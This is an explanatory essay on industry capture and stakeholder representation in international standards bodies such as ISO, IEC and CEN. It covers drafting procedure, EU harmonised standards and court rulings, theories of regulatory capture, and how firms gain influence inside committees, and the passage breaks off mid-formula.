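# Industry Capture and Stakeholder Representation in International Technical Standards Bodies

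## How technical standards are made and how they become binding

International technical standards bodies write common specifications for products, measurements and working methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most fields, and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and electronic ones. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, covers telecommunications, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) covers the internet. Europe has three bodies of its own: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The rules on who may join and vote differ between bodies, but all draw much of their expertise from companies, many of which sell the products that the standards describe.

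That overlap raises the concern of industry capture, in which an affected industry deliberately steers the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. It also raises the question of stakeholder representation, or how far consumers, workers, small firms and public authorities take part in the drafting alongside large companies. Both matter because standards are more than advice in practice. Nobody has to follow an ISO standard merely because ISO published it, but legislators, trade officials, purchasers and judges attach consequences to standards. A text that engineers negotiated in a committee can therefore determine which products reach the market.

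### Kinds of standard

A technical standard is a document that lays down how to make, test, describe or manage something. It is agreed in a recognised body and meant for repeated use.

Interoperability standards let products from different firms work together. A USB-C cable from one company charges a phone from another because both makers followed the same dimensions and electrical rules. Measurement standards specify how to measure something. The ISO setting on a camera, which rates sensitivity to light, means roughly the same across brands because manufacturers test for it in the same way. Product-safety standards set limits or tests that should prevent injury. A toy for children under three fails the European test if a loose part fits wholly inside a small cylinder, because a child could choke on it. Management-system standards apply to an organisation and its procedures. A removal firm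 with an ISO 9001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it handles complaints and corrects mistakes in an orderly way, but the certificate does not guarantee that customers' belongings will arrive undamaged.

Measurement standards look the most neutral of these, but whoever chooses the test conditions also influences which products score well.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC each have one member per country, a national body that casts the country's vote. The United Kingdom's is the British Standards Institution. A national mirror committee follows a particular international committee and decides the country's position on its work. Its members may include companies, trade associations, ministries, universities and consumer groups, in proportions that vary considerably.

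The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure and is the first edition to give both organisations a single set of rules. ISO (2026) told its committees to apply it from 5 October 2026. Under the Directives, a national body must take account of all relevant interests in its country and should consider abstaining if it finds no national consensus. It largely decides for itself who sits on its mirror committee.

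A national body can join each international committee as a participating member (P-member), which must vote and contribute, or as an observer (O-member), which may comment and attend meetings. A body that does not join can still vote on the later drafts.

| Stage | Who acts | Usual time | What the project needs to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least 4 P-members (5 in committees with 17 or more) |
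| Working draft | Experts in a working group | No separate limit | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | P-members, O-members and liaison organisations comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus of the P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | The same two tests as at enquiry |
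| Publication | The ISO or IEC central office | 6 weeks | No further vote |

Suppose Denmark's national body wants an international method for measuring how long a laptop runs on one charge. It fills in a form, nominates a project leader and, if it can, attaches a first draft. A manufacturer that already runs such a test in its own laboratory is well placed to supply that draft. The committee's participating members (P-members) then vote on whether to take up the work, and a vote against counts only if the national body that cast it gives its reasons.

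If the proposal passes, P-members and some liaison organisations (outside bodies with a right to contribute but no vote) appoint experts to a working group. The experts act in a personal capacity, not as formal representatives of the country that appointed them. The group settles the details that will matter most to buyers, such as how bright the screen is during the test. A dim screen improves every machine's test result, but it helps some machines more than others.

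The working draft then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies send comments, and the committee has to respond to each comment. The chair, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project's leader or convenor, can skip this stage if the experts already agree and doing so would not endanger consensus or quality.

Consensus in these committees means general agreement, without sustained opposition on a substantial issue from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tried to hear every party and reconcile the arguments. It need not be unanimous. Under the Directives, the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as "concerned", whether an objection is sustained, and whether consensus exists. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but it need not succeed, and the objector can appeal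 but has no veto. If consensus on a revised committee draft is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it. A consumer group that objects to the dim screen therefore depends on the chair's view of how important consumers are to a laptop standard, unless it can persuade national bodies to vote against the draft later.

Once the draft reaches the enquiry stage, its approval depends on a count of votes rather than on judgement. The count excludes abstentions and any votes against that come without technical comments. If 24 P-members vote, 16 for and 8 against, the draft has exactly the two-thirds support it needs to pass the first of the two tests. If nobody else votes, it fails the second, because a third of all votes are negative. But if eight countries that took no part in the committee also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 8 of 32, and the draft passes. Votes from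 outside the committee can therefore save a draft that a third of the voting P-members rejected, or defeat one that would otherwise have passed.

A draft that passes enquiry without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the group makes technical changes, it may send the text out for a final vote, after which no more technical changes are possible. Under the Directives, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months.

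### Four routes from voluntary to binding

The simplest way for a standard to gain legal force is for a law to refer to it. A legislature can require people to use a named standard, as EU tobacco law does with the ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. It can also leave the standard optional but give a legal advantage to those who follow it.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the aim pursued. A national rule that follows such a standard for a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. A government that wants a stricter rule must be ready to defend it.

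Much then depends on which standards count as international. ISO/IEC name the six principles that the WTO committee responsible for the agreement has adopted for this purpose:

- Transparency: the body makes its work programme and drafts available early enough for comment.
- Openness: relevant organisations from all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: they all have a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process favours no particular supplier, country or region.
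- Effectiveness and relevance: standards respond to regulatory and market needs and do not distort competition.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: bodies help developing countries to take part in practice.

These principles can decide a dispute. In a case between Mexico and the United States over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that an organisation which countries could join only by invitation was not open as the principles require. But the principles mainly protect countries. None of them reserves a place for consumers, workers or any other interest group, so a committee could arguably satisfy all six even if every member worked for a manufacturer.

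Procurement can make a standard binding without legislation. A purchaser writes the standard into the contract, and any supplier who wants the work has to meet it. When the purchaser is a government, that requirement can shape a whole market.

Liability can give a standard legal force after something has gone wrong, when a court uses it to judge whether a supplier met its obligations under a private contract. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes such a case. The specification for a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, called for floors laid on 225 mm of "Clause 804" hardcore, a grade of crushed stone, which Irish Asphalt supplied. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs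 and sued. The Irish High Court found that the stone contained pyrite and did not meet the Irish version of a European standard for aggregates, EN 13242, particularly on sulphur. It held that Irish Asphalt had breached its duty under Irish sales law to supply goods that were of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

EN 13242 was a harmonised standard, which is a standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Such standards belong to a system called the New Approach, which the EU introduced in 1985. According to *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a case note on the Dublin dispute, EU directives under this system regulate only a product's essential requirements and leave the technical detail to private organisations made up of experts and business representatives. The presumption of conformity links the essential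 requirements to the technical detail, and the history of EN 13242 shows how this presumption comes about.

1. The legislature writes essential requirements into a law as broad objectives. Directive 89/106 did this for construction products.
2. The Commission asks a European standards body for the technical detail. Its mandate M 125 of July 1998 gave CEN and CENELEC the task for aggregates, listed the characteristics to cover, and required a work programme that the Commission had to accept.
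3. A technical committee drafts the standard. CEN's committee on aggregates wrote EN 13242 and CEN approved it in September 2002. The mandate also called for annual progress reports and for a check by the Commission that the final drafts complied with its request.
4. The Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, as it did for EN 13242 in March 2003. The legal effect depends on this step. The Journal carries the reference and not the text.
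5. National bodies adopt the standard under a national label, in this case I.S. EN 13242:2002.
6. Authorities must presume that a product which follows the standard meets the essential requirements that the standard covers. Its maker can affix the CE mark and sell it throughout the Union, and member states may not add requirements of their own. The Court ruled against Germany in 2014 for doing so with construction products.

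The standard remains voluntary because a manufacturer may prove compliance in another way. But it must then make its own case for each product, while a competitor that followed the standard starts with a presumption of compliance. The Commission has since requested standards for the EU's AI Act under the same mechanism.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it could interpret EN 13242, since a private association had written it. The CJEU held that it could, because a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published "forms part of EU law". It reasoned that authorities must consult the standard to tell whether the presumption applies. The standard had these legal effects even though manufacturers could offer other proof. Private authorship did not change this, the Court held, because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored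 the work and controlled publication.

The Court relied on the Commission's supervision, but EN 13242 itself gives some reason to doubt how far that supervision extends. For its sulphur test, the standard refers laboratories to another document, EN 1744-1, which CEN had adopted without a Commission mandate. A decisive technical detail can therefore be set in a cross-referenced document that falls outside that supervision.

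Under the ruling, the standard did not bind an Irish judge on how or when to test the stone, because Directive 89/106 governed market access and did not harmonise the rules of evidence in contract disputes. According to EU Law Radar, national law alone governs whether a harmonised standard supplies an implied term of a private supply contract.

Lawyers and campaigners drew different lessons from the case. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads the phrase "part of Union law" as referring only to the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, saw this extension of jurisdiction as opening the way for the European courts to become more involved in standardisation. The environmental group ECOS took the case as confirming, more broadly, that standards indisputably have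 legal effects. In *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), it complains that the procedures for requesting and writing standards had not evolved significantly to match.

The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, of 5 March 2024, which did not arise from a national court's questions. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests that copyright protects, and in 2021 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. FRA's *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, records that the CJEU's Grand Chamber set the General Court's judgment aside. According to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024), the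 Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance therefore create an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Because of the standards' legal status, ordinary citizens could now demand to see the text.

The Court decided the appeal on the public interest in disclosure and did not rule on whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection, so the judgment did not settle whether people who can read a standard can also copy it freely. Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) and CEN-CENELEC's *ECJ* (2024) responded with the same headline, which put the survival of copyright first and the public interest in disclosure second. The headline is accurate as far as it goes, but national bodies earn money from selling standards,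 so they have a stake in that emphasis.

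## What counts as capture of a standards body

Companies write much of the text that courts and authorities later apply as standards. This justifies scrutinizing standards committees, but it does not show that an industry has captured one. The concept of capture comes from the study of government regulation, where scholars disagree about how much evidence is needed to establish it.

### Stigler's account and a stricter test

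A government can forbid products, license trades and hand out money, so every industry has something to gain or lose from it. The economist George Stigler (1971) built a theory of regulation on this fact. He analysed the demand for regulation, which comes from industries and occupations that want to improve their position, and its supply, which depends on how relatively small groups get what they want from the political process. One of his examples was occupational licensing. A licence that takes years to earn may protect clients from bad work, but it also protects existing licence holders from competition.

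Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Suppose a rule costs ten million households €1 a year each and brings five firms €2 million each. Few households will spend an afternoon fighting it, while each firm can afford a lawyer. Stigler concluded that industry, as a rule, acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Readers have identified him with "regulatory capture" ever since, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

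Another economist, Sam Peltzman, later offered a less absolute version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he noted that even rules that improve health or safety on balance can favour large firms. For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one.

Stigler also advised researchers to work out the real purpose of a rule from its effects, by asking who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this shortcut. Any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. They define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests.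 Anyone who alleges it should show:

- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an account definite enough for a critic to prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

An industry's motive to capture a standards body is not enough to show that capture occurred. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it records only what one interested observer expected.

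The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition of capture "exceptionally demanding" because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss think the closest case in the United States is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into the airline business, but even there they find industry action and intent hard to prove. They accept that such a strict definition may miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms far more common.

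Their definition also allows for degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new rule and a new agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the rule's benefits, but the public still gains from having it. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to estimate both what would happen without the rule and what a better rule would achieve. Even a rule written entirely to please an industry is only weakly captured if the public gains something from it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

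Capture can make rules stricter or weaker. Stigler worried mainly about rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms make a rule or its enforcement weaker than the public interest requires, which lowers their own costs.

### When the rule-maker is a private body

The industries Stigler described sought the coercive power of the state, which ISO does not have. A weak ISO standard that nobody adopts does little harm. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes the capture of standards bodies as indirect. Companies influence a private organisation that serves a regulatory function, and this counts as capture only if that organisation then influences public policy. This definition fits harmonised standards well, because the law attaches a presumption of conformity to them, but it fits less well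 when a standard controls a market through purchasing contracts and no policymaker is involved.

A private body may also have no public purpose to be diverted from, whereas a statute gives an agency one. If four manufacturers set up a club to agree on a connector, and the club picks one that suits them, it has done what they founded it to do, and it would be odd to call that capture. The charge makes more sense once a body has accepted some duty to outsiders. National bodies have such a duty under the ISO/IEC Directives, and a European standards body takes one on when it accepts a Commission request. In the European case, the law's essential requirements provide public criteria for judging the result, though these are often vague.

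Evidence of a "shift" is also harder to find in a standards body than in a government agency. If an agency was independent for years before its decisions began to favour industry, a historian can compare the two periods. Companies may have dominated a standards committee since its first meeting, which leaves no earlier period to compare. The investigator then has to work out what a committee under less pressure would have written, perhaps by looking at a similar standard from another body.

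The usual warning signs of capture are much less useful in standards bodies. When an official leaves an agency for a company it regulates, people reasonably ask whose interests the official was serving. A committee expert may openly work for such a company the whole time. That job gives the company an opportunity to steer the text, but an investigator still needs evidence that the company used this opportunity against the public.

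### What capture is not

The committee that writes a test of laptop battery life has an industry majority if nine of its twelve experts work for manufacturers. That majority describes the committee's composition, and the committee could still write a fair test.

The committee will also rely on industry expertise, because few people outside the companies know how their batteries behave. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that firms can influence a regulator without corruption, because officials who know much less than the firms find it hard not to defer to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources all make capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example. But this reliance on industry becomes capture only if companies exploit it, for instance by supplying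 the measurements that favour a dim screen and withholding the rest.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision. It may fail, or it may persuade a committee to correct a mistake. Wei and colleagues would not call it capture if companies successfully pressed for a policy that benefited the public.

Compromise is harder to judge from outside. Suppose a consumer group wants laptops tested at a screen brightness of 300 nits, manufacturers want 100, and the committee settles on 200. The consumers did not get what they asked for, but they may have accepted a good argument about how people use laptops. A figure in the middle does not prove the process was fair either, because a manufacturer who expects the committee to choose the midpoint can open with an unreasonably low number.

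### The charge as an argument

Most accusations that companies have captured a standards body rest on four premises, though critics seldom state them all:

1. Affected companies hold most of the seats.
2. Those seats give them influence over the text.
3. Their interests diverge from the public's on the matter at issue.
4. The resulting standard differs from what the public interest required.

Counting seats can give a misleading measure of capture. "Industry" may include buyers as well as sellers, and an airline that buys engines wants something different from the firm that makes them. A university researcher may depend on a company's money, and a company engineer may have little interest in the clause under discussion. A list of who attends the international meetings also leaves out the national mirror committees that shape each country's vote. A convincing count would record each participant's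 employer and funding, sort companies by how the standard affects their costs and sales, and cover both the international and the national committees.

Even a large majority may have less influence than it appears to, because consensus rules give objectors some protection and a committee may reject a poor proposal however many people support it. A single well-prepared company, on the other hand, can have more influence than its one seat suggests if it supplies a draft that everyone else only edits. The best evidence of capture is therefore the history of the text: who proposed a clause, who objected, what reasons the committee gave, and whether it treated similar comments differently depending on who sent them.

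Companies and the public often want the same thing. A manufacturer does not want its products to injure customers, and a maker of safe equipment may gain from a strict standard that its cheaper rivals cannot meet. To establish that their interests conflict, a critic has to show who would pay for a stricter version of a particular clause and who would suffer from a weaker one. Internal cost estimates can help, as can statements a company made to investors without expecting the committee to read them.

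The last premise is the hardest to establish, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. In interviews on AI policy, Wei and colleagues asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and collected 14 distinct goals, including innovation, privacy and community empowerment. A critic who chooses the goal after reading the standard can make almost any standard look captured. Judgement is still possible if the critic names the benchmark beforehand, such as an injury rate or an essential requirement in a law, and explains why it matters more than the alternatives. Independent tests can then show whether products that follow the standard meet that benchmark.

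All four premises could be true without any capture. For example, an influential company majority might write a bad safety standard because it trusted an outdated study. The argument also needs a link between the companies' deliberate action and the particular defect. Carpenter and Moss include this link in their test and say that claims of capture very often omit it.

### A plug and a safety threshold

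Suppose six companies make home batteries that store solar power, and their engineers fill every seat on a committee. Their first standard fixes the shape of the plug that connects a battery to the house. Several shapes would work equally well, and customers benefit mainly from all six companies using the same one. The committee's decision doesn't count as capture, even though the companies had complete control, because nobody can point to a different shape that the public needed.

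The answer could change if the six companies shared a patent on the chosen shape and charged newcomers €50 a plug when an equally good free design was available. Evidence that they chose the shape to keep rivals out would support a charge of capture, though probably weak capture, since customers might still be better off with an expensive common plug than with six incompatible ones.

The second standard sets how long a battery's casing must contain a fire. In a block of flats, much of the damage would fall on neighbours, who neither bought the battery nor sat on the committee. The invented figures below give the average costs over the life of one battery.

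| Rule | Cost of casing | Fire damage to neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | €0 | €150 | €150 |
| Contain fire for 5 minutes | €20 | €90 | €110 |
| Contain fire for 15 minutes | €60 | €10 | €70 |

The committee chooses five minutes. Compared with the 15-minute rule, this saves €40 on each casing but costs the neighbours €80. If the public interest means the lowest total cost, which is open to challenge, the committee chose the wrong threshold. Suppose the companies also had data showing that residents needed 15 minutes to escape, and agreed to withhold it from the national bodies that voted on the draft. That would be good evidence of corrosive capture. If the companies had honestly relied on a faulty study, the standard would be just as dangerous, but this would not be capture.

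Whether the capture is weak or strong depends on what the standard replaced. If there was no protection before, the standard reduces the total cost from €150 to €110, so the capture is weak. If fire inspectors used to test each model themselves, and their checks kept the total to €80, then a standard that ends those checks by creating a presumption of conformity leaves the public worse off, and the capture is strong.

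Carpenter and Moss think that firms can unite more easily around lighter regulation, which lowers costs for all of them, than around barriers that help some firms and hurt others. The six companies might therefore agree on the fire threshold much faster than on the plug. Open conflict over one clause is not evidence that competition between companies protected the public on another clause.

### What two studies of AI policy can show

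Researchers have begun to study capture in AI policy, but mostly in legislatures and the press. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They selected people for their expertise and availability rather than at random. The interviewees worked in government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

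Agenda-setting (steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. These counts reflect how many interviewees considered a method important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Most interviewees worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Yet most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

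Wei and colleagues discuss standards bodies in only a few sentences. They cite interviewees who thought that such bodies were open to capture, that industry had more resources to take part, and that its over-representation could make capture easier. One interviewee suggested that some companies might be delaying standards work on purpose. These are informed opinions about what could happen. Wei and colleagues do not trace a clause through a committee or compare a finished standard with a public benchmark, and they warn that their results may not apply to international institutions.

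Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, worked from news reports instead. They developed a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories from earlier research and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts, then applied it to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Two people read each article separately and then agreed on its labels.

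They counted 249 instances and found at least one mechanism in all but 11 articles. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. But the readers often disagreed at first. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters.

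The label "mechanism of capture" also covers much that Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture. A company's public complaints about unfair rules, or its exaggerated claims about its technology, fall under one of the 27 headings whether or not any rule changes. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent or causes of capture, so their list is more useful as a guide to conduct worth investigating.

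Two of the mechanisms concern standards. In one, a consortium dictates practices without other relevant stakeholders, and in the other, a dominant company uses its market position to do the same. Neither was among the ten most common, and neither closely fits a committee where consumer groups can get a seat but lack the staff or technical knowledge to use it. Birhane and colleagues also filtered the Reuters articles in a way that made news about standards committees less likely to appear. They kept only articles whose headlines contained at least one term from a list, which included "policy", "summit" and the names of large technology companies, but not "standard".

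## How companies gain influence inside a committee

Only national bodies vote in ISO and IEC, so a company that wants a particular clause in a standard has to work through them and through the experts who write the text. Most ways of doing this are routine, and some help everyone else on the committee.

Suppose a committee is about to write an international test for household smoke alarms. An invented manufacturer, Halden, sells alarms that react quickly to open flames but slowly to smouldering furniture. Halden wants the test to use open flames.

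### The first draft and the data behind it

Before the project exists, Halden writes down the flame test that its laboratory already runs and offers the text to its national standards body, which attaches it to the proposal. The working group therefore starts with a document to edit. An expert who prefers another test must explain what is wrong with this one and then write a replacement, so most experts correct the wording and leave the structure alone.

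The structure then becomes harder to change. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains that ISO and IEC committees decide the scope and basic principles of a standard first and the details later. They cannot reopen what an earlier stage settled unless the members reject the draft outright. A consumer group that first sees the smoke-alarm draft at the enquiry stage can ask for a stricter pass mark, but it will struggle to add a smouldering-fire test that the scope leaves out.

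Test data can have a similar effect. Halden lights 200 test fires, chooses which results to show the group, and proposes a pass mark that fits those results. The other experts may doubt the figure, but few have a fire laboratory where they could repeat the tests. The tobacco industry's research body, CORESTA, was in a comparable position when ISO wrote its cigarette tests.

The rules for objections add to companies' advantage. Büthe and Mattli report that committees can overrule objections made without technical reasons, and have done so. This makes it hard for a government to block a standard for purely political reasons, but it also means that a committee may not have to consider an objection from someone who has no measurements.

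### Timely information and a single national voice

Halden could supply the draft only because it knew a project was coming. Büthe and Mattli built their theory of influence, institutional complementarity theory, around this kind of knowledge. It predicts that if two countries are equally rich and powerful, firms from the country whose domestic system for writing standards better fits the international body will have more influence over international standards. The better fit may be an accident, because many national systems took shape long before international standards mattered much.

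A country's standards system fits ISO and IEC well if it gives firms timely information about new projects and helps the country speak with a single voice. Firms need the information in time because early decisions are hard to reopen, and a single voice matters because committees try to accommodate each national body's technical objections. If two groups of American firms make opposite demands, neither can claim that meeting its demand would satisfy the United States. Money and technical skill matter too, but Büthe and Mattli expect these to differ mainly between rich and poor countries.

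The theory predicted a European advantage because Europe and the United States organise their standards work differently. A European country usually has one national body with a hierarchy like ISO's, which passes news down to firms and combines their views into a national position. CEN and CENELEC let the Europeans agree among themselves before they go to ISO or IEC. The United States has several hundred organisations that write product standards, including some 300 trade associations and about 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with one another and depend on sales of their own standards, so they treat news from ISO as a benefit for paying members. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the country in ISO, but it does not head a hierarchy that could impose a common position.

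Other theories predicted no such gap between American and European firms. If state power decided the outcome, the firms would do about equally well, because the United States and Europe have similar economic and political resources. If engineers looked only for the best technical solution, no region would lose systematically.

To test these predictions, Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, used an online survey that they ran between September 2001 and May 2002. They sampled firms in five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. The firms were in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and a firm's chance of selection rose with its share of the industry's employment. About 32% responded, which gave 1,385 sets of answers, mostly from standards managers and technical experts. Büthe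 and Mattli's later chapter gives these results:

| Survey answer | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Standards will increasingly be developed internationally | 87% | 95% |
| Standards should be developed first and foremost internationally | 52% | 93% |
| Early involvement is important or very important to influencing a standard | 73% | 79% |
| The firm typically knows of a new standard by the enquiry stage | under 70% | 83% |
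| The firm rarely asks its national standards organisation to act for it | 65% | 41% |
| The firm often asks it to do so | 3% | 16% |

The first proposals for new standards also differed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms'. On a five-point scale, where 2 meant "sometimes" and 3 meant "about half of the time", the average was 2.42 for American firms and 2.06 for European firms. A European firm was 6.9 percentage points more likely than an otherwise similar American one to take part "often", and 11.5 points less likely to do so rarely or never. Both American and European firms seldom asked their governments for help.

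Larger firms took part more, but Mattli and Büthe found that this effect disappeared once they controlled for other differences between firms. Size can still matter indirectly, because one of those differences in the later analysis was whether a firm's employees had served on a standards committee before, and large companies can more easily spare people for such work.

Büthe and Mattli's book *The New Global Rulers* puts the theory to a harder test by adding the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes rules for company accounts. The book draws on surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews, as they explain in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* in The Regulatory Review. In finance, American institutions are better than European ones at sharing information early and agreeing on a position, and American interests tend to prevail.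 This reversal is good evidence for the theory because a general European talent for standards work could not explain it.

American critics have a simpler explanation for the European advantage in product standards. They complain that European countries increasingly vote as a bloc in ISO and IEC, according to AICGS (2011), a research institute on German-American relations. Bloc voting could help explain who wins a final ballot, but not why American firms hear about new projects later.

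The surveys are limited because they are more than twenty years old and rely on firms' own reports. The political scientist Graz also warns in *Global corporations and the governance of standards* against overstating the transatlantic contrast, since both systems rely on private companies and struggle to involve weaker groups.

Büthe and Mattli also ask which country's firms win, which is not the same as asking whether the public loses. A single national position may not represent the whole nation. Graz cites an inventory, taken in 1987, 1997 and 2007, of the Swiss committees that follow ISO and CEN work. Business representatives sat on more than 90% of these committees and consumer representatives on about a fifth.

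### One company in seven countries

A multinational does not have to depend on one national body. Büthe and Mattli expected a European subsidiary to make an American firm behave more like a European one, and they allowed for this in their analysis. Halden, which has affiliates in seven countries, could go further:

1. Each affiliate joins the mirror committee in its own country, as any local firm might.
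2. Each offers the national body an engineer for the international working group.
3. The seven engineers agree on a position before the group meets and then argue for it separately.
4. They report back to their mirror committees, where they may be the only people who attended the meeting, and recommend how the country should vote.

Suppose the working group has 30 experts and each of the seven mirror committees has 12 members. Suppose also that 25 countries, all P-members, later vote on the draft.

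| Where influence is measured | Halden's share |
|---|---|
| Experts appointed to the working group | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Experts at a meeting that only 15 attend, including all seven from Halden | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Seats on each of the seven mirror committees | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Votes that Halden casts itself | 0 of 25 |
| National votes if it persuades two of the mirror committees | 2 of 25 (8%) |
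| National votes if it persuades all seven | 7 of 25 (28%) |

Halden therefore has nearly a quarter of the voices but no formal votes, while a rival with a single engineer has one voice in 30, however good its evidence. Halden's advantage is greatest in the working group, where the experts settle the technical details by discussion. A convenor who hears the same objection from seven countries may mistake it for broad international opposition, although it comes from one company.

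The formal vote gives the other countries some protection, because Halden has to win over a mirror committee in each of the seven countries. If it wins over all seven, it can block the draft. A vote of 18 to 7 in favour meets the two-thirds requirement, but 28% of the votes are negative and the limit is 25%. If 28 or more countries voted, the same seven could no longer block the draft alone. A company could also recruit allies to join mirror committees shortly before a ballot, a practice critics call vote packing.

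A register that listed each expert's parent company would reveal that the seven engineers share an employer. It would be less useful if Halden paid a fire-safety consultant who joined a mirror committee under the name of her own small firm, did not disclose Halden as a client, and obtained a place in the working group. Her colleagues would take her for a neutral specialist and might ask her to draft the compromise between Halden and its critics.

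It is hard to tell how often this happens, because counts of participants by category do not show who is paying the consultants. Graz cites a study of the committee behind ISO 14000, a family of environmental management standards, in which consultants, industry and standards organisations together accounted for more than 70% of the participants at plenary meetings.

### Years of attendance and committee offices

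International committees meet for years, and participants or their employers pay for the travel and working time. A company that sends the same engineer to every meeting has a delegate who remembers why the group rejected an earlier proposal and knows which other delegates might change their minds. A charity that can afford only one trip may win an argument in March but be absent in October, when the group reopens the paragraph and the company can argue its case again without the charity there to respond.

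Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe bargaining in consensus standards committees as a war of attrition. When the parties cannot pay each other off or find a real technical compromise, the one that holds out longest wins.

Long attendance also qualifies people for office. A company can release an experienced engineer to serve as chair of a committee or convenor of a working group, and cover the cost. The engineer may then influence which clause the group discusses first, who redrafts it and when the discussion ends. Chairs in ISO, the IEC and the IETF also decide whether their group has reached consensus. In the IETF, which calls this "rough consensus", a steering group then reviews the chair's decision and invites comments from the whole organisation.

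In ISO, a national body holds the secretariat that administers a committee, so a company has only indirect access to it. According to Graz, Germany, the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and China hold about 75% of these secretariats. Büthe and Mattli note that secretariats offer opportunities to set the agenda.

### How commercial conflict slows a committee

Economists have measured one effect of competing interests, which is delay. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked a slowdown in IETF standards between 1993 and 2003 to the rapid commercialisation of the internet. The manuscript of the article, Simcoe (2010), starts from a model in which every committee member sponsors a design and the group can adopt only one. A member whose design loses will accept the winner if

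π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

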